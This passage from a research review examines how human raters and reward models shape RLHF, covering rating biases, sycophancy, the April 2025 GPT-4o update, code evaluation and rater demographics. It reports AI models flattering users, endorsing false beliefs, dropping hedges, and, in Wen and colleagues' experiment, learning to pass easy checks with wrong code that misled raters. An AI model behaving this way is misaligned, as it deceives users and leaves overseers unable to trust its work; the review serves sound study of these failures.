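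Although raters disliked jargon in this test, reward models may still learn to favor it from raters' choices, partly because features in ordinary data occur alongside other qualities. The researchers examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs and found that when only one answer contained jargon, it was the chosen answer 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. An expert's answer may contain both technical terms and better information, and a rater who chooses it for the information has made no mistake. But the reward model may still learn to score the terms themselves highly, and this error can be seen only when a test presents the jargon without the expertise.

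### How much of the fault lies with raters

These results suggest that the split between rater bias and reward model bias differs by feature, though they don't give exact shares. Much of the preference for structure comes from people, since raters chose the list about as often as the reward models did, and the training data already favored structure. The reward models seem to have amplified a small preference for jargon, since they chose it more than twice as often as raters did when it came with no other advantage.

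The reward models' bias toward length and vagueness is harder to explain. In the training sample, these features had about the same correlation with the choices as in the altered pairs, where people disliked padding. The sample therefore shows no clear preference that the reward models could have learned. The cause might be elsewhere in the data or in the pretrained networks the reward models were built on. Training otherwise identical reward models on different ratings from the start would be a more direct test, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not do this.

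The human judgments in this comparison are also uncertain. The measure of agreement is the average share of a pair's three votes that went to the winning answer. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, or slightly less if they could also call a tie. The raters scored 71.9% on length, 74.1% on sycophancy and 77.3% on jargon, so many individual verdicts could have gone the other way with three different people. Some of the 39.4% conflict must come from this noise. The difference in overall rates, such as 47.5% against 20.9% for jargon, is firmer evidence because random errors partly cancel out over 100 pairs. Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 85.7%, but those raters were three of the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

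The Skywork collection includes OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter biases like these, so it too is not a pure record of human taste. The study is therefore good evidence that reward models can rely on surface features more than people do, but weaker evidence of how much any particular group of raters contributed to this.

### When a cue is also evidence of quality

Many of these cues can be informative. A longer answer often covers more, and a citation lets the reader check a claim. A simple correlation between length and ratings therefore can't show whether raters are making a sensible inference or are biased. To tell the two apart, a study has to change either the cue or the quality while holding the other fixed.

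Citations are a useful example because a researcher can check whether they support the text. *Search Arena* (2025) checked the citations in answers from chatbots with web search and compared them with users' votes. In its statistical model, more supporting citations raised an answer's chances of winning a vote, with a coefficient of 0.29. Irrelevant citations had almost the same effect, at 0.27, and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users seem to have rewarded citations without checking them.

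Other raters were more discerning. In *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, people clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Length also swayed them less, with a coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Raters can see this fault without opening a source, which fits the idea that they check what is easy to check. The platforms differ in their users and questions as well as in how much effort checking takes, so comparing them does not prove that idea.

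### Length

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text made them no more helpful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards longer answers in the ratings. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) re-examined the ratings in Anthropic-HH and found a consistent but modest lean towards longer answers, with length, sentiment and politeness each having only limited influence.

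Newer reward models can have the opposite fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top model in a standard ranking, on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

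An older reward model did no better than chance at choosing the correct answer when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above it. The likely cause is probably not raters but the models' developers, who had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

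Overcorrecting for length also causes errors when people want the detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports on a 2025 study of two methods for weakening the link between length and reward. Both methods lowered the reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

### Confidence and stated doubt

There is stronger evidence that raters dislike expressions of doubt than that they prefer expressions of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) searched preference datasets for phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I'm certain", and phrases that weaken it, such as "I think". Strengthening phrases were slightly more common in the answers raters rejected, so raters showed no preference for them, but they did lean against weakening phrases. A reward model penalised weakening phrases heavily, and models trained with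 RLHF used more strengthening phrases than weakening ones, while base models did the reverse.

This dislike of hedging may be sensible when a hedge reflects real ignorance, so a fair test has to keep the answer fixed. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise identical answers. They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer. All five reward models instead scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

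Training on such scores encourages a model to drop its hedges whether or not it is right. The effect on other signs of confidence is less clear. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models convey doubt, cites a 2023 finding that confidence stated as a number became better calibrated after RLHF, meaning that it more closely matched how often the model was right. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words became less well calibrated. Raters' dislike of hedging therefore explains overconfident wording better than it explains overconfidence in general.

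### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the best documented of these problems, partly because researchers can include a false belief in a prompt and count how often the model endorses it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five chatbots from three companies. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer.

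"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human ratings encourage models to tell users what they want to hear. The study used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic-HH for 23 features, such as truthfulness, and measured how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

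The researchers then tested the reward model for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. A bare correction also gives no reasons, so its low score may partly reflect a lack of detail. Against corrections that explained the error, the persuasive answer usually lost, though it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters, who did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably on harder topics.

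#### From a lean in the ratings to a change in behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this behaviour more common. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share p of the reference policy's answers endorse it. With the reward r and the penalty β as before, ideal training changes that share by:

$$\Delta = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

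Here m_agree is the average of e^(r/β) over answers that endorse the belief, and m_correct is the same average over answers that correct it. If 20% of answers endorse the belief at first and each has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction, the share rises to 40% with β at 0.5 and to 97% with β at 0.1. If the reference policy never endorses the belief, p is zero and the share stays at zero. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh many corrections when β is low.

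To connect the rewards to the ratings, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer, and average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one:

$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer chosen})}{P(\text{correcting answer chosen})}$$

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the ratings exactly, the learned reward favours agreement on average whenever B is above zero. Agreeing answers can win most pairs even when B is negative. Suppose the agreeing answer gets 55% of the votes in each of nine pairs but only 5% in a tenth. It wins nine of the ten pairs, but B is about −0.11, so the reward favours correction on average.

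The experiments used 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question that contained a user's mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of these questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

However, the experiments measured reward models, not raters. The theory traces a biased reward to the ratings by assuming unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. Bharadwaj and colleagues found reward models with preferences that raters do not share, a kind of error these assumptions exclude. Newer reward models still often reward sycophancy. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the reward models could otherwise judge correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer between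 24% and 63% of the time.

#### What was there before the ratings

Some sycophancy appears before models are trained on human ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it at each available stage of training in five families of open models. In one test, they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. Every base model shifted its answers towards the claim, and shifted them more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong.

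Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version gave them up more often. This change appeared after the models were trained to imitate example answers, before any training on preference comparisons. Preference training reduced it in one family, Tülu 3, and increased it in another, OLMo 2. Yao and colleagues mainly tested small models on multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may differ in large chatbots. Even so, their results are evidence against attributing all sycophancy to raters. Sharma and colleagues likewise found some sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of its reinforcement learning, and two of the kinds they measured increased during it.

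### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failed update to ChatGPT shows how users' approval can add to the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

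The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable replies. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI says that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

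The checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

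Unlike paid raters, users who click these buttons are judging replies to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes ratings more sycophantic, since a person who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that repeats it. Nobody has yet tested this directly. The GPT-4o episode cannot settle it because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its account an early assessment, and did not publish a comparison with the same update minus the thumbs data.

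## How well people judge code, and what models learn from their mistakes

Code is one of the few subjects in which researchers can measure raters' mistakes directly, by running two programs and seeing which one works. Judging code also demands a lot of expertise, since a program can look tidy and still crash on an input the rater never considered.

Running a program reveals only some of what matters about it. Tests can show whether a function returns the right results for chosen inputs, and counting processor instructions shows how much work it does. Security is harder to test because a vulnerable program usually behaves normally until someone attacks it. Static analysers, which scan code for known unsafe patterns without running it, catch only some of these weaknesses. No automatic check can settle how many comments a program should have, since that depends on who will read it.

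### Correctness, speed and security

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, collected pairs of short Python programs and used automatic checks to establish which program was better, so that raters' judgments could be checked. In 660 pairs, one program passed an extensive set of tests and the other failed. In 352, one needed fewer processor instructions. In 207, a static analyser had found a vulnerability in one program, and the other was a repaired version that passed the same scan. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair, and the majority decided. Two thirds of the team had computer science degrees, and 95% had programmed for more than two years.

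The majority scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. But an undecided pair counted as half right, so these scores combine wrong choices with failures to choose. The published margins make it possible to separate the two:

| Property | Score | Undecided | Chose the better program | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 5.7% |
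| Efficiency | 74.9% | 10.6% | 69.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 59.7% | 73.9% | 22.7% | 3.4% |

The developers rarely picked the vulnerable program. They saw no difference in nearly three quarters of the security pairs, and when they did choose, they were right about 87% of the time. They made mistakes about efficiency far more often, picking the slower program in almost a fifth of the pairs.

The developers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Nobody reported low confidence on any of the three properties. Developers reported "very high" confidence on 19.2% of security judgments but only 11.3% of efficiency judgments, although they scored 15 points lower on security. Some were presumably sure that two programs were equally safe when they were not. A few of those judgments may have been reasonable, because a static analyser can flag code that poses no real danger in context.

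When people miss a difference between two programs, the training signal for that difference weakens. Storing the majority verdicts as preference comparisons, with undecided pairs settled by a coin toss, would give Bradley–Terry reward gaps of about 1.73 for a correct program over an incorrect one, 1.09 for a fast program over a slow one, and only 0.39 for a secure program over a vulnerable one. Training on those rewards would push a policy much less strongly toward secure code than toward correct code.

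Assuming that undecided raters choose at random is also optimistic, because they may go by surface features instead. If the vulnerable programs had more polished comments, and raters chose them for that reason in more than 63% of the undecided pairs, the vulnerable programs would be chosen in most of the security pairs overall. The reward model would then learn to prefer them.

Comments mislead automatic judges. Liu and colleagues trained small models on code without comments to pick the better of two programs. Restoring the comments in the test pairs, which didn't change what the programs did, lowered one model's accuracy at judging correctness from 63.0% to 59.1% and another's from 59.5% to 53.3%. The experiment involved only models, so how much comments would have swayed the developers is unknown.

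The developers easily beat the language models of 2024 on correctness, where the best model scored 68.9%. Part of that lead may come from how the researchers built the correctness pairs, in which a person had always written the right program and a model the wrong one. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that model judges systematically underrated human-written code and tended to overrate code from other models. Both biases would have favoured the wrong answer here. The models did better than the developers on efficiency and security, with top scores of 81.2% and 99.5%.

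Good human judgments were also expensive. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, so a majority verdict took more than 23 minutes of work. Liu and colleagues estimated the cost at $6.10 a pair, assuming California's minimum wage, which is far below what most developers earn.

### When raters can run the program

A newer project, *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), is a public site that lets people see programs run before they vote on them. A user asks for a program, two unnamed models each write one, and the site runs both. Users can click through the web pages or games, edit the code and run it again. The site shows both results at the same time so that users don't favor a model just for being faster. In five months it recorded more than 14,000 conversations. The researchers kept only those with at least two turns and some executed code, which left 4,731 votes.

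To check the votes, Zhuo and colleagues gave 470 of the conversations to two experts with more than five years of programming experience. The experts judged them blind, ran every program and had ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.61) and the other 86.0% (0.72). They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time (0.67), so the original voters matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to differences in how people try out a working program, such as which buttons they press or how much they mind a clumsy error message.

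Agreement was higher here than the 73% among InstructGPT's contractors. Running the code probably helped, but nobody judged the same programs without running them for comparison. The voters also included 15 recruited volunteers, most with a master's degree or a doctorate, so part of the result may reflect agreement among experts. And over half the requests were for websites or games, where people can judge much of the result by looking at the screen.

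The comparison is cleaner for model judges, because Zhuo and colleagues tested the same judges with and without the results of running the code. With the results, agreement with the human votes rose from 54.6% to 63.8% for GPT-4o and from 58.7% to 66.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that can read screenshots. Most other judges improved too, but InternVL3-78B's agreement fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

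Running a program reveals only the faults that appear while someone is using it. The site recorded 5,557 sessions in which users tried a program's interface, and 72% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to see that a booking form accepts a date, but unlikely to expose a crash on 29 February or a page that leaks passwords. Experts who also judge by trying the program can miss the same faults, so their agreement with the voters doesn't show that the votes were correct.

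### Preferences with no wrong answer

People sometimes disagree about which program is better even when both work. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem in different styles. The programs in a pair differ in commenting, modularity (how much the code is split into separate functions), complexity (how quickly running time or memory use grows with the input) or readability.

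The raters were 73 experts with computer science degrees, all of whom had passed a test on telling the styles apart. Three of them rated each pair of programs from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by an average of 1.93 points for commenting, 1.81 for modularity, 1.67 for complexity and 1.49 for readability.

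For comparison, two people who picked whole numbers from 0 to 5 at random, each equally likely, would differ by 1.94 on average. One expert's rating of a pair about comments therefore seems to help little in predicting another's. Each expert may still be consistent in wanting more comments or fewer, so this doesn't mean that they answered at random. Because Mokhova and colleagues designed the pairs so that neither program is wrong, more expertise would not be expected to bring the ratings together.

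Liu and colleagues had the same problem when they asked developers which of two programs they would use. They sampled pairs for 309 programming tasks, but only 145 pairs remained after they removed ties and conflicting choices. Cleaning a dataset this way makes people's preferences look more consistent than they were.

Mokhova and colleagues also had language models rate the pairs, and it is easy to misread the comparison. For people, the disagreement score is the average distance between individual ratings:

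$$a_{\text{human}} = \text{average of } |h_j - h_k| \text{ over all pairs of experts}$$

For a model, it is the distance between the model's rating ℓ and the experts' average m:

$$a_{\text{model}} = |\ell - m|$$

An average lies between the individual ratings, so it's easier to be close to the average than to another person's rating. In one published example, two versions of a program that generates Fibonacci numbers differ only in their comments. Three experts gave ratings of 5, 1 and 1. The distances between these ratings are 4, 4 and 0, so the human score is the average distance, 2.67. The experts' average rating is 2.33, so a model that answered 2 would score 0.33, even though no expert gave that rating. The overall scores of 1.74 for people and 1.25 for the model Qwen3-Coder-30B are therefore not evidence that the model agrees with experts better than experts agree with each other.

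The models also had problems judging style. Many changed their preference when the researchers swapped the order of the two programs, and most gave far more extreme ratings than people did. The exception was GPT-5, whose ratings had an overall spread much like the experts', though it often differed from them on individual pairs. In its explanations of its choices on complexity, it sometimes favored an inefficient program because the code looked simpler.

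### Learning to pass a rater's checks

A model trained on human judgments of code can learn what raters fail to check. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model became better at arguing for wrong answers, and they ran a second experiment on difficult programming problems.

The researchers had too few human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they designed a substitute. In a pilot, raters usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. This reward correlated at 0.59 with raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. The full set of tests, which defined whether a program was correct, correlated at only 0.49 with raters' verdicts.

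Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs that the model had written before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. On problems that the model got wrong both times, they approved 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after. Their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, not far from the rate expected from guessing, while the programs were barely more likely to be correct.

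The students put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each instead of 540 and writing a few more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for, such as reading past the end of a list, and its tangled code made the remaining errors harder to find. In one case, its program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training.

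This training used no human ratings, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of what ratings teach a model. It shows more directly that when a reward checks only easy inputs, a model can learn to handle those and little else. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward in a control experiment, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled raters far less often. The sample was small. Nine of the ten students made more errors after the model's original training, but the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

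#### A challenge to the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code from the original experiments and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They corrected and reran the question-answering experiment that used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena data, and found no support for the original claim. With all the corrections, training seemed to make the model much more accurate rather than more misleading. But they also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, so the bugs may not account for the whole difference.

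One of the best-known findings about RLHF is that the share of wrong answers raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. That result comes from the experiment that failed to replicate, so it is no longer good evidence of what ordinary training does.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other two experiments, and both remain unreplicated. One was the programming task. The other was a version of the question-answering task whose reward model was based on judgments made without a time limit. In that version, raters' acceptance of wrong answers had risen from 41.0% to 65.1%. The programming task also had a serious fault, because training truncated about 35% of the prompts before they reached the model. A model that can't see the whole problem has little chance of solving it, so satisfying the two easy tests may have been the only way to earn a reward. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the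 general claim that optimising for human feedback gives a model incentives to mislead people.

### Bugs in answers that raters called flawless

There is more direct evidence that raters miss errors in real training data. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out faults in ChatGPT's answers. To obtain code with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs and describe them. They then asked other contractors, from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT, to review the code.

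These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, far longer than the developers in Liu and colleagues' study. Even so, both CriticGPT and the ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, and less because the bugs were difficult or the reviewers lacked knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.

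The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

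The difference between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critiques helped raters see. CriticGPT chose which answers to flag, and those were likely to be worse than average. It also invented bugs more often than people did, so some critiques may have persuaded raters of faults that weren't there. Most of the tasks were not about code. Even with these limits, the 6% figure shows that a second opinion alone would have missed many of the flagged problems.

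McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on the corrected ratings, so the effect of the missed errors on ChatGPT is unknown. They also warned that a critic could replace some human biases with consistent biases of its own.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to models as judges of code. In *LMR-BENCH* (2025), AI agents tried to reproduce code from language-model research. Automatic tests gave the most accurate results, followed by people and then model judges. The model judges compared programs closely with a reference solution and could reject a correct one that used a different approach. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* attributed 19% of a model judge's wrong rejections to simple misreading of the code. These studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to what newer models can catch. They do suggest that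 success at writing useful critiques for people doesn't guarantee success at giving final verdicts, or vice versa.

### Giving experienced reviewers more weight

If some people judge code better than others, training can give their judgments more weight. Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, tried this with code review, in which programmers comment on each other's changes before a project accepts them. Researchers train models to write these comments by having them imitate reviews on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Standard training gives every comment the same weight, whether it warns of a crash or suggests a different punctuation mark.

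Lin and colleagues measured a reviewer's experience as the share of a project's earlier changes that the person had written, or the share that they had reviewed. They then multiplied the training loss for each comment by a weight:

$$\omega = e^{1+s}$$

Here s is the reviewer's share, from 0 to 1. A newcomer's comments (s = 0) get a weight of 2.72, and those of someone responsible for everything (s = 1) get 7.39. The higher the weight, the more the model is penalised for failing to reproduce the comment. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer noticed that a missing value would crash the program. The reviewer had written 33% of the earlier changes to that part of the project and reviewed 37%. The average of the two, s = 0.35, gives a weight of 3.86, or 1.42 times a newcomer's.

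The researchers trained on about 141,000 comments and compared the results with those of a model that weighted every comment equally. Generated comments that applied to the code rose by 29%, and those that identified functional faults rose by 129%. People assessed both on 100 randomly chosen examples, so the counts behind these percentages were small. Each also seems to be the best result among 12 versions of the method, and a typical version would have gained less.

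This evidence concerns imitating written reviews, and the method could work differently on preference comparisons. Experience is also only a rough sign of quality. Lin and colleagues cite a study of one open-source project in which general coding experience was most strongly linked to useful reviews, while experience with the particular file had no significant link. In their own tests, experience within the surrounding folder worked best.

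Giving experienced reviewers extra weight is easier to justify when they are better at finding bugs than when they merely have different tastes. Mokhova and colleagues' experts disagreed widely about comments. On that question, extra weight for experience would give more influence to whoever had contributed most to a project, so a newcomer who needs more explanation would have less say over how much the model provides.

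### Tests in place of ratings

When a program has good tests, developers can label training data without asking anyone which version is better. Fang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Beyond Correct Patches* (2025) for a model that repairs faulty programs and explains the repairs. They started with code that 53 novices had written for three introductory exercises and made altered copies to obtain 534 programs. Three language models proposed repairs and explanations.

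A response counted as preferred if its repaired program passed every test and GPT-4 gave the response an average score of at least 4.0 on seven qualities, including clarity and completeness. Other responses counted as rejected, which produced 6,284 preference pairs. People reviewed a sample of 100 of GPT-4's scores but did not choose between the responses. After the model was trained with a modified form of DPO, the share of its repairs to novice programs that passed all the tests on the first attempt rose by 5.71 percentage points.

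Liu and colleagues also avoided human raters when they trained their judging models on about 62,000 pairs of programs. Roughly a third of the pairs came from real revisions to open-source programs, and they treated the later version as the better one. For the rest, a large language model corrected code from a smaller one. Neither method guarantees that the preferred program works, because a revision can introduce a bug and a model can make a bad correction.

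Such projects show that researchers no longer need human comparisons to produce a large preference dataset for code, but not how far tests had replaced human code ratings at the large AI companies by 2026. The case for replacing ratings with tests is strongest for self-contained problems with known answers, such as programming exercises. Tests are harder to use on much of the code that people request from a chatbot. As Liu and colleagues point out, a program may be an incomplete fragment, or may need particular hardware and exact versions of other software to run.

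Tests can also be wrong. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) describes a benchmark whose problems and tests come from language models. Some of the tests called a function by a name the problem never mentioned, or required a particular message for an unusual input when the problem hadn't specified one. A correct program would fail these tests every time, so using them in training would introduce a systematic bias. The researchers found similar faults in BigCodeBench, which people had annotated by hand.

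To remove such faults, *AutoCodeBench* had people check whether each test was correct and matched its problem. These raters also saw a language model's reasoning and its verdict on a checklist, which probably saves time but could lead a tired or uncertain rater to accept the model's opinion. The checking still depends on human expertise, and a mistake can do more damage than one bad preference comparison because a single faulty test may reject thousands of correct programs.

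### The judgments that tests leave to people

A person, or a model imitating one, still has to decide what a program should do before a test can enforce that decision consistently. For example, if a user asks for code that averages a list, a test for an empty list needs an expected result. The code could reasonably return zero, return nothing or report an error, and the right choice depends on what the user plans to do with the answer.

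Appearance and ease of use also need human judgment. In one BigCodeArena conversation, a user entered a date and a video link into an event planner, and the form worked, but the user complained that the page looked boring and asked for brighter colours and more emojis. A functional test would have passed the page with or without these changes. Ordinary tests also miss most security weaknesses unless someone has thought of the attack, and social bias in generated code unless someone has written a check for it.

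Explanations of code have to suit their readers. Fang and colleagues had 200 developers compare their model's explanations with those of other versions. Beginners preferred the new model's explanations in 71.5% of comparisons, and developers overall also preferred them more often than chance would predict. GPT-4 produced the training labels for those explanations, so people's main role was to judge the finished model. This takes much less work than labelling thousands of pairs, but it can show whether a model's scores match what readers find useful.

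The choice of raters matters because users differ in how well they can detect faults in code. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which students on an introductory programming course correctly understood code and its AI-written explanation in only 32.5% of tasks. An experienced programmer may find the error in a plausible but wrong program within a few minutes, while a beginner is more likely to trust it. The same mistake by a rater can therefore lead to worse service for beginners.

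## Who the raters are and how background changes ratings

It is hard to check whether raters resemble the people who use a model, because developers seldom publish who did the rating. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, note that most language datasets contain no information of any kind about their raters. Kirk and colleagues gathered the figures from several early RLHF projects that did report them and set them beside their own PRISM dataset:

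| Rater pool | People surveyed | Countries | Under 35 | 55 or older | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 19 of 40 | Ten, led by the Philippines and Bangladesh | 74% | 5% | 89% |
| Anthropic's main raters | 28 | United States | 46% | 0% | 71% |
| Anthropic's red team, who tried to provoke harmful answers | 115 of 324 | United States | 25% | 16% | 64% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 38, with nearly half in the US or UK | 50% | 20% | 59% |

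InstructGPT's contractors are the best-known commercial group, but fewer than half of them answered the survey. Those who did were young and highly educated but not mainly American. Four came from the Philippines, four from Bangladesh and three from the United States. Anthropic's 28 raters, who supplied more than 80% of the feedback for its helpfulness and harmlessness data, all lived in the United States. The 533 people surveyed for a similar project at DeepMind all lived in Britain. Early raters therefore came from different countries at different companies, and the make-up of one company's pool can't explain a bias in another company's model.

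PRISM is broader but still uneven. About 65% of its participants are white, and 99% of its text is in English. The researchers recruited through Prolific, which limited their reach. They sought fluent English speakers living in their country of birth, and about 70% of those eligible were in the US or UK. All 6,584 eligible people in Africa lived in South Africa. The comparison also has no figures on raters' politics, which few early projects seem to have recorded.

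These figures are old, and companies have published little about the people who rate their current products. Surge AI, a data company whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had contracted with more than a million workers by 2025, but that number doesn't show who rated which model. Companies are more open about data they release for research. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a set of safety ratings from Google researchers, describes its raters in detail. So does *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), from a team mostly at Meta. That team hired 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of their comparisons are in languages other than English. But a research dataset is weak evidence of who rates answers for the same company's chatbot.

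### From crowd workers to specialists

Early projects often used crowd workers, who pick up short tasks on a website. Developers now also pay people trained in fields such as medicine, law and programming to give judgments, and rates vary accordingly. PRISM paid £9 an hour, while Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90, depending on a rater's country and level of education. Low-paid general work continues, and workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity often received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

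Hiring specialists should reduce mistakes on questions with right answers. A doctor is more likely than a layperson to notice a dangerous dose. But a pool selected for advanced degrees will also differ from the public in age, income and other traits linked to education. The doctor may misjudge whether a frightened patient with little schooling would understand the reply.

Experts and the public often disagreed about safety in the Google data. Aroyo and colleagues had 104 members of the public and Google's safety experts judge the same 350 chatbot conversations. The experts' label conflicted with the public majority's in 34% of them. The experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

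The experts also write the guidelines that Google's raters follow, so they may have been applying company policy where others used their own sense of what is harmful. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the public was wrong. The conversations were unusually difficult too, because people had written them to provoke bad answers. Still, a developer who replaced a broad pool of raters with specialists would change many of the labels on material like this.

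### Who judges code

Code raters must be able to program, which narrows the pool before a developer makes any other choice. For example, most of the raters in the studies by Mokhova and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues had computer science degrees.

Programming remains a mostly male profession, and a pool of raters drawn from professional developers will tend to reflect that imbalance. The people who ask language models for code are more varied. Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM participants without regard to technical skill, and 27% of those who had already used a language model had used one for technical or programming help. The people affected by software are more varied still, since they include everyone who fills in a form or applies for a loan online.

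A rater's gender or nationality should have little effect on how they judge whether a sorting function returns the right order. It could matter more when a program contains assumptions about people. Suppose a model writes a registration form that requires a first name and a surname of at least two letters each. Raters whose names fit the pattern may try the form, see it work and approve it, though it would reject anyone with a single name or a one-letter surname. A pool of raters with similar backgrounds could plausibly lead to worse software in this way, but this is an inference. It is not known whether men and women, or developers in different countries, rate code differently.

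### Differences by age and region

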